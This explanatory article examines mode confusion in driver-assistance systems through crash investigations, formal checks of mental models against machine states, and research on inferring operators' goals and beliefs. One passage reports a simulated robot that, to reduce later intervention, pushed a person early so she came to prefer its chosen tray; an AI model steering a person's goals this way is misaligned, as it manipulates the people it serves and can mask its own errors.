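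By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (99%) had received the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many drivers selected the single pull. NHTSA also asked Tesla for that number, as Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall* reported. Tesla first replied on 1 July 2024 and requested confidential treatment for the entire reply, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) includes no public version. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to RQ24009, and there is still no public evidence that the change reduced mode confusion.

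### Right about the mode, wrong about the car

All the deaths in NHTSA's three groups occurred in the 211 crashes where the car hit something in front of it. Most of these drivers probably knew that Autopilot was on, so a clearer indicator would have given them no new information.

In 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. NHTSA could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

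NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It thought the name might contribute, since "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, while rival makers prefer words such as "assist". The crash data are consistent with drivers expecting too much of the system but don't establish it, because a driver who fails to brake for a visible lorry may have trusted the car to stop or may not have been looking.

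In each of two fatal crashes in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. BlueCruise is Ford's partial automation, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to keep watching the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

A driver who expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle would have been wrong, but understandably so. Ford designed the speed control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for any vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and Ford worried that cars would brake hard for no reason in fast traffic. The owner's manual warned that speed control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit.

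Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of the technology to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in such conditions.

### San Antonio: a driver who knew the system

On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, Texas, a man following directions to a charging station hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing its driver. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped.

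The Ford's driver had bought the car new, and it had covered more than 11,000 miles. The NTSB found evidence that he understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were. He also seems to have kept track of its modes. Twice earlier in the trip, BlueCruise switched from hands-free to hands-required operation and displayed an alert, and each time the car detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds.

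In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the centre screen for about four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. The car had alerted him twice to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

The NTSB blamed distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the NTSB inferred the overreliance. Drivers also look at navigation screens in cars without automation, and "overreliance", like "complacency", explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that the driver looked away.

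To support its explanation, the NTSB cites on-road research, including studies by Reagan and colleagues in 2021 and 2025, in which drivers were more likely to handle phones and other devices when using partial automation than when driving manually. Other on-road studies found that drivers using partial automation also looked away from the road for longer at a time. These findings make it more likely that BlueCruise encouraged this driver to look away, but they don't show that he misunderstood the system. He may have known that the car needed watching but failed to act on that knowledge, like the pilots who understood their autothrottle but forgot to disconnect it.

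### Philadelphia: a monitor that was wrong about the driver

The crash in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 is much weaker evidence about what drivers believe, because it had many other possible causes. At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman drove at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit and hit two stopped cars, killing two people. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre (the legal limit is 0.08), and a blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. She was probably using a phone. Another car had swerved around the stopped cars just ahead of her and may have hidden them from her until late.

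The NTSB included overreliance on BlueCruise among the causes of the crash. But it did not interview the driver and could not establish how familiar she was with the system. Alcohol, speed and phone use are enough to explain why a driver would fail to brake, whatever she believed about her car.

A camera on the car's steering column tracks where the driver is looking, and throughout the last five seconds before the crash the system rated her as attentive, with high confidence. But an image from that camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

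Investigators recreated her position with another driver in the same model of car. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera could measure the direction of his gaze, but the phone and the road lay in the same direction.

In San Antonio, the system also rated the driver as attentive, but for a different reason. It issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. People see little in so short a time when they aren't expecting a hazard. In a 2022 laboratory study that the NTSB cites, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe showed participants brief views of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. Participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

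The NTSB has asked for monitors that add up repeated short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Those changes would catch both patterns, but they would not detect what a driver is thinking about. In an interview published by Fortune (2024), the automation researcher Missy Cummings said that you can have your eyes on the road and "be a million miles away in your head".

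These errors matter for any assistant that infers what its operator knows. If it treats a forward gaze as proof that the driver has seen the hazard, it may withhold a warning she needs. Without alerts, she could also reasonably but wrongly conclude that she is watching the road closely enough.

### What drivers say they believe

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five partial automation systems, telling them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was designed for hands-free driving.

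This supports NHTSA's concern about the name. But the IIHS surveyed drivers in general rather than owners, so the result shows what a name suggests to people unfamiliar with the car, not what they believe after driving it for a year.

In a later IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, published in 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These drivers may not be mistaken, since someone can feel comfortable doing something she knows she shouldn't. Any mistake would be about who is in control rather than about the mode. The three groups had also chosen different cars, so the survey can't separate the effects of the systems from differences between the people who buy them.

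Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot. Most had also used a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that works on city streets. Some interviewees said the automation switched itself off at random and they could not work out why. Others said it switched off for lack of attention when they had been supervising it.

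Those drivers knew that the mode had changed but not why, so they could not predict when it would happen again. Nordhoff and De Winter found them through online Tesla communities, and 30% were engineers, so they probably knew more about the system than most owners. If they couldn't explain what it did, less enthusiastic drivers are unlikely to do better. The interviews don't show how common the problem is, though, and drivers couldn't report changes they had missed.

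Many of the same drivers also had a good sense of the automation's limits. They switched it off on roads they didn't know and before situations they expected it to handle badly. They had learned some of these limits by watching it fail. A driver cannot safely learn about rare failures this way, and she may never have encountered a stopped vehicle in a highway lane at night before.

### Katy: a driver who said self-driving was on

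On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, failed to turn where the road ended and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). Despite its name, the feature, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is partial driving automation.

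The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) uses data from the car to confirm that the driver had engaged the feature, but adds that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

This could have been mode confusion. Perhaps he thought the car was controlling its own speed and did not realise that he was overriding it with the accelerator. But he may have pressed the accelerator believing it was the brake, which would be a mistake about the pedals rather than the automation. He may also have known that the pedal would override the speed control and expected the car to keep steering safely. A medical emergency or a deliberate act would involve no false belief. We can't tell from his statement which of these happened, because by "on" he could have meant that he had engaged the software or that it was in full control, and people's memories of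 a crash are often unreliable.

According to the headline on Condon's article, a human was steering the car. The NTSB's preliminary account, published on 15 July 2026, mentions only the accelerator, not whether the driver or the software was steering, and leaves the probable cause undetermined. To tell mode confusion from a slip of the foot, investigators would need to know what the display showed, whether the driver tried to brake or steer, and how he had used the accelerator on earlier trips with the software engaged.

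## Finding mismatches before the system is in use

Designers can look for mode confusion before anyone drives the car. They already know every mode and what changes it. If they also write down what a driver is likely to believe about the modes, they can look for differences between the two descriptions.

Each description is a state machine, which consists of a list of states, a list of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. The designers decide which machine states match which beliefs. Then they start both descriptions in a matching pair of states, feed them the same inputs, and look for a reachable pair that doesn't match. Engineers can work through small examples by hand. For larger ones they use model checking, in which a program examines every reachable combination of states.

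### A car with three states and a driver with two

A simpler car than the earlier one has an On button that starts speed control and steering assistance together, and an Off button that stops both. A firm turn of the wheel cancels the steering assistance but leaves speed control running. The system therefore has three states, but the driver thinks of it as either off or on, and takes "on" to mean that the car holds its speed and stays in its lane.

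| Input | Machine is off | Machine has speed control only | Machine has speed control and steering | Driver believes "off" | Driver believes "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press On | Speed and steering | Speed and steering | No change | On | No change |
| Press Off | No change | Off | Off | No change | Off |
| Turn the wheel firmly | No change | No change | Speed only | No change | No change |

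The machine's "off" matches the driver's "off", and "speed and steering" matches her "on". "Speed only" matches neither belief.

The machine and the driver's belief about it both start at "off". Pressing Off or turning the wheel changes nothing, and pressing On moves both to states that match, so no single input causes a mismatch. From there, pressing On again changes nothing, and pressing Off returns both to "off". A firm turn of the wheel puts the machine in "speed only", but the driver still believes it is "on". The shortest sequence that leads to a mismatch is therefore On, then a firm turn. Pressing On again would restore automated steering, but the driver has no reason to press it because she thinks the system is already on.

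The answer depends on what "on" means to her. If she took it to mean only that the car holds its speed, "speed only" would match it too, and the search would find no mismatch. Designers who define a match too loosely can therefore miss real mismatches.

### Checking the two repairs

One repair is to have the system resume steering when the driver lets go of the wheel. Letting go becomes a new input that switches the machine from speed only back to speed and steering, and doesn't change the driver's belief. The check still fails after On, firm turn, but the mismatch now lasts only while she is turning the wheel, when she is doing the steering herself. The designers could reasonably require a match only when she isn't turning it, and the repair passes under that weaker rule.

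It passes partly because the example has no worn lane markings. Suppose steering can resume only where the camera sees lane markings. The search then finds a new sequence of three inputs: On, a firm turn, and letting go where the markings have worn away. After this sequence, the driver has relaxed her grip but the car isn't steering.

The other repair is to make a firm turn switch everything off. The machine then has two states, like the driver's model, but the check still fails after the sequence On, firm turn, because the machine is off and she still believes "on". For the check to pass, her model needs a new rule that a firm turn changes "on" to "off". The only reachable pairs are then the two matching ones. She might learn the rule from the manual, or she might feel the car slowing and work out what has happened, in which case there would be a mismatch until she did.

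### The MD-88 altitude capture

Rushby and colleagues applied the method to an episode from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Just after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture, because the new mode would level the aircraft at 5,000 feet.

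A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and back into an ordinary climb, with no altitude capture armed to stop it. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and then disarmed. The display had changed to show this, but nobody could have read it in a tenth of a second.

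The analysis gives the pilot a simple mental model with three states: holding an altitude, capture active, and neither. In this model, once the capture is armed, it stays active until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it. The machine also has a levelling-off mode, which the analysis counts as "capture active" when comparing the machine with the mental model.

The descriptions contain no altitudes, only events such as "near" and "arrived". Rushby lets these events happen in physically impossible orders. That can cause false alarms, but for this type of check it can't hide a mismatch that a more realistic version of the same model would contain.

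Rushby's search took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer. It found a three-step sequence that led to the captain's mistake: arming the capture, getting near the altitude, and selecting a climb rate. This is only modest evidence for the method, since Rushby already knew what had gone wrong.

The results for the repairs are better evidence. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had examined the same problem by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft levelled off. When Rushby made that change, the search found that pressing the altitude hold button would now disarm the capture while the pilot still believed it was armed. He reversed that part of the change, and the search found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off would believe he had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then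 made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. The final search covered all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

That clean result assumes the pilot knows when the autopilot will ignore the button. In Rushby's code, the condition that makes the autopilot ignore the button also stops the mental model from registering the press. A real pilot might not know that the button does nothing at that moment, and would then make much the same mistake as a captain who presses a disabled go-around switch. Rushby also says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot, so the exercise demonstrates the method but doesn't show that the repair would work on a real MD-88.

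He then modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any time. He gave this pilot a light showing whether the capture was armed and had her read it before every action. The search found no mismatch after any of her actions. But the model pilot always reads the light and registers what it shows, unlike some of the pilots in the 747 experiment.

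### Whether the display shows enough

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a test of whether an interface gives operators enough information to predict what the machine will do. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes how the test combines separate models of the machine and the user and searches for three kinds of mismatch. In an "error" state, the user's model indicates one mode while the machine is in another. In a "blocking" state, the machine can make a change that the user's model leaves out. In an "augmenting" state, the user's model includes a change that the machine won't make.

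A display can cause such trouble even for someone who understands the system perfectly, if two machine states look the same but respond differently to the same input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyse an example from one of Degani's own drives. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 mph. Traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He lifted his foot, expecting to slow down for a turn, but just below 40 mph the cruise control took over and the car surged into an empty intersection.

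The controls looked the same as if he had switched the cruise control on but never set a speed. In that state, the car would have kept slowing when he lifted his foot. To predict what the car would do, he had to remember pressing a button many miles earlier. Andre and Degani deliberately require the interface to work without such memory. This requirement is strict, but sensible for a state that can last an hour.

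The three-state car fails this test if one light means "on" whether or not the car is steering. It passes with a separate steering light. A driver who never looks at that light would still be wrong, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to prevent the confusion.

### A definition, and a wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion mathematically. They describe the machine and the mental model as processes that take part in events, such as a joystick movement or a motor command. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the process may refuse to perform next. Let P be the machine as the operator perceives it and S the operator's model of it. The two are consistent if

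traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

The machine must do everything the operator's model requires and nothing the model rules out. A mode confusion occurs when either condition fails for behaviour that matters to safety. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes cases where the operator knows which mode the machine is in but is wrong about what that mode does.

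The three-state car shows why the second condition is needed. After a firm turn, the car drifts towards the lane line. Under the driver's model, the car must steer back, but it doesn't. Comparing traces alone would miss this problem, because the car has done nothing that the model rules out.

The test runs in only one direction, so an operator's expectations can be vague. For example, a caller who expects either a ringing or an engaged tone isn't surprised by either. Many other methods require the two models to be equivalent, and would count this harmless vagueness as a fault.

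Bredereke and Lankenau tried their definition on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair at the University of Bremen. The user steers with a joystick, and the software brakes or steers around obstacles. They found one confusion while they were still writing the models. When the chair turns, its back swings outwards and may approach an obstacle behind the user. The software then brakes for something he can't see, while he believes he alone is controlling the chair.

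The automated search covered about 100,000 states and found two more:

- The user can push the joystick forward and then right before he feels the chair respond to the first command. Bredereke and Lankenau considered this minor at 6 km/h.
- The user believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. In fact he could turn them while it stood still. Someone starting close to an obstacle may need to do this, because steering after the chair has begun to move produces a wider curve.

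The user was Axel Lankenau, who had read the wheelchair's source code, so it is impressive that the search exposed a false belief of his. But he and Bredereke removed that confusion by correcting his mental model. They dealt with the hidden obstacles in the model by assuming that he knew the limits of his vision, though they also suggested a warning light. Their final proof that no confusions remained therefore applies to a well-informed Lankenau, and a new user could still hold both false beliefs.

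### Whose mental model?

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) points out that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, but modelling its operator takes much more work. Interviewing operators is an obvious starting point, though Bredereke and Lankenau warn that people learn and forget, focus on what seems relevant to their current task, and may believe one thing while acting on another.

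Rushby and colleagues prefer a generic model based on training material, because one pilot's peculiar belief is weak evidence against a design. But training material describes what pilots ought to believe, and it can also be wrong about the machine. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, wrote out 44 rules for how four autopilot modes on the Boeing 737 start and stop. He found the operations manual incomplete and sometimes mistaken, so he also had to consult instructors, a maintenance engineer and a simulator.

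Javaux proposed two ways pilots simplify such rules. In the first, they forget conditions that are almost always met. For example, the altitude hold button works unless the aircraft is following the radio beam down to the runway. Pilots rarely want to hold altitude then, so many remember only that the button works. When the exception arises, they press it repeatedly and nothing happens.

In the second, pilots expect go-around mode to level the aircraft off automatically near the selected altitude, because several other climbing modes do. But on this aircraft it does so only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the tail trim is in a suitable position. Both conditions are usually met, but if either isn't, the aircraft may climb through the selected altitude while the pilot waits for it to level off.

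Rushby suggests applying these simplifications to the model in the training material and then running the comparison. This is probably the best way to choose a mental model, because it focuses on mistakes that many operators are likely to share. A driver of the three-state car may have read that a firm turn of the wheel cancels the steering, but if she rarely makes one, she is likely to forget this and end up with the two-state model.

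The evidence for Javaux's account is still limited. He estimated how often conditions arose by interviewing instructors, and many of the difficulties he explained were already known. Instructors also confirmed several difficulties he had predicted, which is stronger evidence, but he had not yet tested his predictions in experiments.

### Assistants with no short list of states

Engineers chose the MD-88's modes and could list them, but no such list exists for an assistant based on a large language model, because anything earlier in a conversation may affect what it does next.

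Some parts of such an assistant can still have well-defined modes. Its designers decide when it may act without permission and how a person can take over, and they can compare those rules with an operator's expectations as they would for an autopilot. Recent work makes it easier to build models of both the system and the operator for this comparison. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) generates a state machine for a four-mode safety system that sits between an operator and an autopilot, then checks that the state machine can't get stuck. The check doesn't cover what the operator expects the system to do. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) translates three computer models of human thinking into state machines by hand, but doesn't run an automated check on them.

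Researchers can try to recover a state machine for the assistant's learned behaviour from records of what it has done. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for language-model agents by noting which step directly followed which. The resulting machines are small, take milliseconds to build, and help predict an agent's next step and whether it will fail.

A designer could compare one of these machines with an operator's mental model, but the machine would contain only the transitions that appeared in the records. If someone built a machine this way from recorded trips in the three-state car, and no driver on those trips had turned the wheel firmly, it would have only two states, off and on, and would match the driver's false belief. Javaux's work suggests that rare transitions are the ones operators forget, so the transitions a designer most needs to check are likely to appear least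 often in the records.

Asking operators to predict the assistant's behaviour avoids the need for a list of states. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) tests software that infers a program from someone's actions. For comparison, 25 people saw the first 20 steps of a person's movements and were asked to predict the next five. The same set-up was used to test how well people predicted agents that followed a known state machine. Designers could show operators an assistant at work in the same way and compare their predictions with what it does. This would reveal mismatches only in the situations the designers thought to include.

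Operators may also misunderstand what a system is learning from its actions, which a list of those actions would not show. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analyses 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn by trial and error. Observers often mistook exploration, in which an agent tries actions to find out what works, for random behaviour or a failure to learn. If an assistant keeps learning after its release, even a correct mental model of it can go out of date, so the assistant may have to infer what its operator believes while they are working together.

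## Inferring intent when the operator is wrong about the assistant

An assistant can record everything a driver does with the wheel, but it has to infer why she does it. Suppose the driver of the three-state car gives the wheel a firm nudge, which cancels steering assistance. She may have wanted to steer for herself, or she may have wanted a little more room beside a lorry and expected the assistance to carry on. The wheel could move the same way in both cases, so the assistant can't work out what she wanted without also considering what she believed the nudge would do.

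Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, can handle both at once:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief)

The left side is the probability of a combination of goal and belief, given the action. On the right, the first term is the probability that an operator with that goal and belief would take this action. The other two terms are the probabilities of the goal and the belief before the action. The ∝ means that the assistant calculates the right side for every combination and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

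Multiplying P(goal) by P(belief) assumes that the two are independent before the action is observed. This is a simplification, since a driver who overestimates what the car can do probably also wants more help from it.

### Actions that make sense to the person who chose them

To fill in the first term, the assistant needs a theory of how people choose actions. The usual one is that they mostly do what looks good to them, with some inconsistency:

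P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is how well the operator expects the action to turn out, given her goal and her beliefs, and β sets how reliably she picks the action she rates highest. When β is 0, she chooses at random. When β is 1, she is about seven times as likely to choose an action she rates two points above the alternative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use a rule of this kind for a robot arm that helps people reach for objects. An action scores well if it brings the arm closer to the object the person wants, and loses points for the effort it takes.

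The inference depends heavily on whose predictions go into Q. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) calculate Q from what the person expects the machine to do. They observe that methods for inferring goals usually assume people know how the machine works, and attribute bad choices to random noise or a known bias in people's thinking. False beliefs, however, produce more consistent mistakes than noise does. A careless driver errs in various directions, but a driver who wrongly thinks a nudge is harmless will cancel the steering in the same way every time.

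### What the nudge means

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the nudge, there is a 0.7 chance that the driver wants to keep steering assistance and a 0.3 chance that she wants to steer for herself. There is a 0.4 chance that she wrongly thinks a nudge leaves the assistance on, and a 0.6 chance that she knows a nudge turns it off.

| What she wants | What she thinks a nudge does | Probability before | Chance that she nudges | Probability after |
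|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep assistance | Leaves it on | 0.28 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Keep assistance | Cancels it | 0.42 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Steer for herself | Leaves it on | 0.12 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Steer for herself | Cancels it | 0.18 | 0.6 | 28% |

A nudge is unlikely in the third row because a driver who wants to take over but thinks a nudge won't work would press Off instead.

Adding the last two rows gives a 31% chance that she wants to steer for herself. An assistant that assumed she knew the rule would use only the two rows in which she thinks a nudge cancels the assistance. It would compare 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for wanting control with 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for wanting help, and conclude that there is a 72% chance she wants control. The two calculations use the same nudge and the same guess about her preferences, but give opposite answers about what she probably wants.

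The answer depends heavily on how common the false belief is. If only one driver in ten held it, the chance that she wanted control would be 58%. Model checking can show which false beliefs to include in the calculation but not how many drivers hold them, so a designer also needs evidence from real drivers, for example from asking them to predict what the car will do.

Now suppose the driver takes her hands off the wheel just after the nudge. A driver who knows the car has stopped steering would hardly ever do this, and neither would one who wants to steer. Say the chance is 0.6 for a driver who wants help and thinks it is still on, and 0.05 for any other driver. The probability that she wants help and wrongly thinks it is still on then rises from 58% to 94%, and the probability that she wants control falls to 4%. If she keeps her hands on the wheel instead, the probability that she wants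 control rises to 47%.

For the assistant that assumes the operator knows the rule, her letting go provides no information about her goal. It assigns letting go a probability of 0.05 whichever goal she has, so its estimate that she wants to steer stays at 72%, even though nobody is steering. The only sign of trouble is that she did something to which it had assigned a very low probability. A designer could use that as a warning that the assistant's calculation leaves out the true explanation.

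The best evidence comes late. In most of the steering-override crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the car crashed within five seconds of the override, and some of that time may already have passed when a driver lets go.

### Learning what people expect from the controls

Reddy and colleagues built software that estimates an operator's false beliefs from her actions and then uses that estimate to help her. People first attempt tasks with goals the software already knows, such as landing on a marked spot. The software searches for a set of physical rules under which their actions would have been close to the best available. These rules may differ from the real ones, because they are an estimate of what each person expects the controls to do, which Reddy and colleagues call an internal model of the dynamics.

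Afterwards, the software can help even when it doesn't know the goal. When the person uses a control, it predicts the result she was expecting and carries out the real action that comes closest to producing it:

executed action = the action a that minimises D( T_believed(next state | state, her input) ‖ T_real(next state | state, a) )

T gives the probability of each possible next state, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The driver beside the lorry expects her nudge to move the car slightly further over and leave steering assistance on, so the software would search for an action that produces that state. This requires an estimate of what she expected to happen next, but not of where she is going.

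Reddy and colleagues began with simulated users because they could set the users' beliefs and check whether the software recovered those beliefs. In one simulation, a user tried to reach a target on a seven-by-seven grid but was mistaken about what the buttons did, so a button she thought moved her left might move her down. The software recovered the mistake much more easily when it was the same across the whole grid than when it varied from square to square.

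In another simulation, the user steered a point towards a target and believed the keys set its velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. The point kept drifting after she let go, so she overshot the target or left the area. The software identified exactly this mistake, and with its help she tended to go straight to the target. A further simulation tested whether the software could infer what a mistaken user wanted. A standard method that assumed she understood the controls failed, but it worked when it used the software's estimate of her beliefs.

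They then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game where the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The software assisted each player using a model learned from earlier players' unassisted rounds. Reddy and colleagues later compared this model with one learned from the player's own unassisted rounds, and the two agreed.

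The players' actions made the most sense in a slower version of the game with weaker forces. They seemed to underestimate gravity, and without assistance they often hit the ground. With it, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft stable.

The players' ratings fit this account. They seem to have felt that the game was now doing what they meant, not just what they pressed. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

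But the study doesn't show that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones require too much calculation. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player, and the study had no comparison group that simply played a slower game.

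So the experiment is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that it worked by identifying a false belief. The difference matters to a designer who hopes to correct the belief, though it may not to a player who only wants to land, because explaining gravity won't help someone whose problem is slow reactions.

Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), also describes software that changes what people see instead of what their controls do. It models how a person updates her beliefs from a display, then chooses a display that should lead her to an accurate belief. In another Lunar Lander study with 12 people, the software exaggerated the craft's tilt indicator by a different amount for each player, and the players kept the craft more level. This software deals with mistakes about the craft's current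 state, whereas the 2018 software dealt with mistakes about how the craft responds to the controls.

### When the belief is about the assistant

In Lunar Lander, the software's inferences about the player did not change the game's physics, but a car can act on what it infers about its driver and so make her belief about it true. If she expects the car to keep steering after her nudge, and it does so because it inferred that expectation, she was wrong only about what it would have done without the inference.

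Something similar may have happened to the Lunar Lander players. Their agreement with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" rose from 4.58 to 6.00 with assistance. They may have learned more about the physics, but it's at least as likely that the assisted game behaved more like the one they had imagined.

The assistant's response also affects what can be inferred from the operator's next action. A driver who lets go of the wheel after the car has stopped steering probably misunderstands what it is doing. But if the car has kept steering, she may have let go because she felt it take the bend by itself. An assistant that keeps steering therefore loses some of the evidence about whether she had misunderstood.

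She also learns from the response. If steering assistance stays on after several nudges, she has good reason to think it always will, and the 0.4 in the example should rise. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, include this learning in the calculation. They represent the person's internal model as a set of numbers that changes with what she does and sees, and they train a neural network to predict how it changes. Because she sees the robot's actions, the robot can choose actions that teach her.

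The researchers trained the network on recordings of 12 people learning to control a robot arm, then tested the teaching on 10 others. These participants used hand gestures to guide the arm around a diamond-shaped path, while the arm consistently lagged in one direction. When teaching, the robot exaggerated the lag at first so that people would notice it sooner. Participants' commands were closer to ideal than when they learned without teaching (p = 0.001). However, they didn't feel that they had improved or understood the arm better, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The robot also contributed half of every command in the teaching condition, so the result doesn't show how well participants would have managed alone afterwards.

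In Tian and colleagues' simulations, some people learned only from large discrepancies between what they expected and what happened. In the robot-arm task, the robot never fully corrected their beliefs and had to keep intervening. A driver who ignores a small grey icon may also learn only from large discrepancies.

The other difficulty is that the robot's help can change the person's goal. One simulated person wanted to put an object in a tray, not realising that only one of the three trays had enough room. The robot knew which one, and was instructed to complete the task with as little intervention as possible. It pushed hard early on, and the person came to prefer the tray with room. Nobody had instructed the robot to change the person's mind, but doing so reduced how much it had to intervene later. This was harmless because the robot was right about the tray. If it had been wrong, it might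 have taken the person's agreement as proof that it had inferred her goal correctly.

An assistant can also be wrong about itself. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, describe a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that answers questions such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?" A question like this reveals something about what the user believes, so the robot doesn't need a complete model of her mind. A language model compares the question with the robot's records and looks for one of these explanations:

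- The robot has no record of that type of object.
- It knows the type but hasn't detected one in the room.
- It has never been trained to perform the action.
- It can normally perform the action, but a necessary condition isn't met, such as an open microwave door.
- It can do what the user asked about, and she was wrong to think it couldn't.

The user can then correct the robot. If its records list the microwave as closed, she can say that it is open, and the robot updates the record. Besch and colleagues tested explanations and recovery suggestions on 40 recorded situations, three times each. The robot correctly explained every failure to detect an object and 79% of unmet conditions. The second figure rose to 92% when they added a glossary of unusual names, such as the IKEA product name that the robot's database used for a kitchen cabinet. They have not yet tested whether users find the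 explanations helpful.

The correction procedure gives the user a lot of authority. If she insists that an object is there and the robot's vision software can't find it, the robot asks her to guide the arm to the place and adds the object anyway. That makes sense for a cup on a table, but an operator who is wrong about the assistant could use the same procedure to replace a correct record with her mistake. The robot's approach also depends on her noticing that something is wrong and asking about it, which operators with mode confusion often don't do until late.

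### Estimating what a person thinks a robot will do

A robot's estimate of a person's mental model of the robot is called a second-order mental model. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether software could build one from a person's movements, using essentially the formula at the start of this section. They recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid without colliding with a simulated robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the player. Before each set of trials, the players learned which strategy the robot would follow and had to answer a question to show they understood.

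Brooks and Szafir used ten people's data to tune the software and tested it on the other 92. Given the player's destination, the software correctly identified which strategy the player thought the robot was following 45% of the time, against 25% by chance. The correct strategy was among its top two guesses 79% of the time. It mainly confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed place, and the random robot with the chaser. People can safely pass close to either robot in the first pair and should keep away from either in the second, so their paths showed more clearly whether they thought the robot was safe than what they thought it would do.

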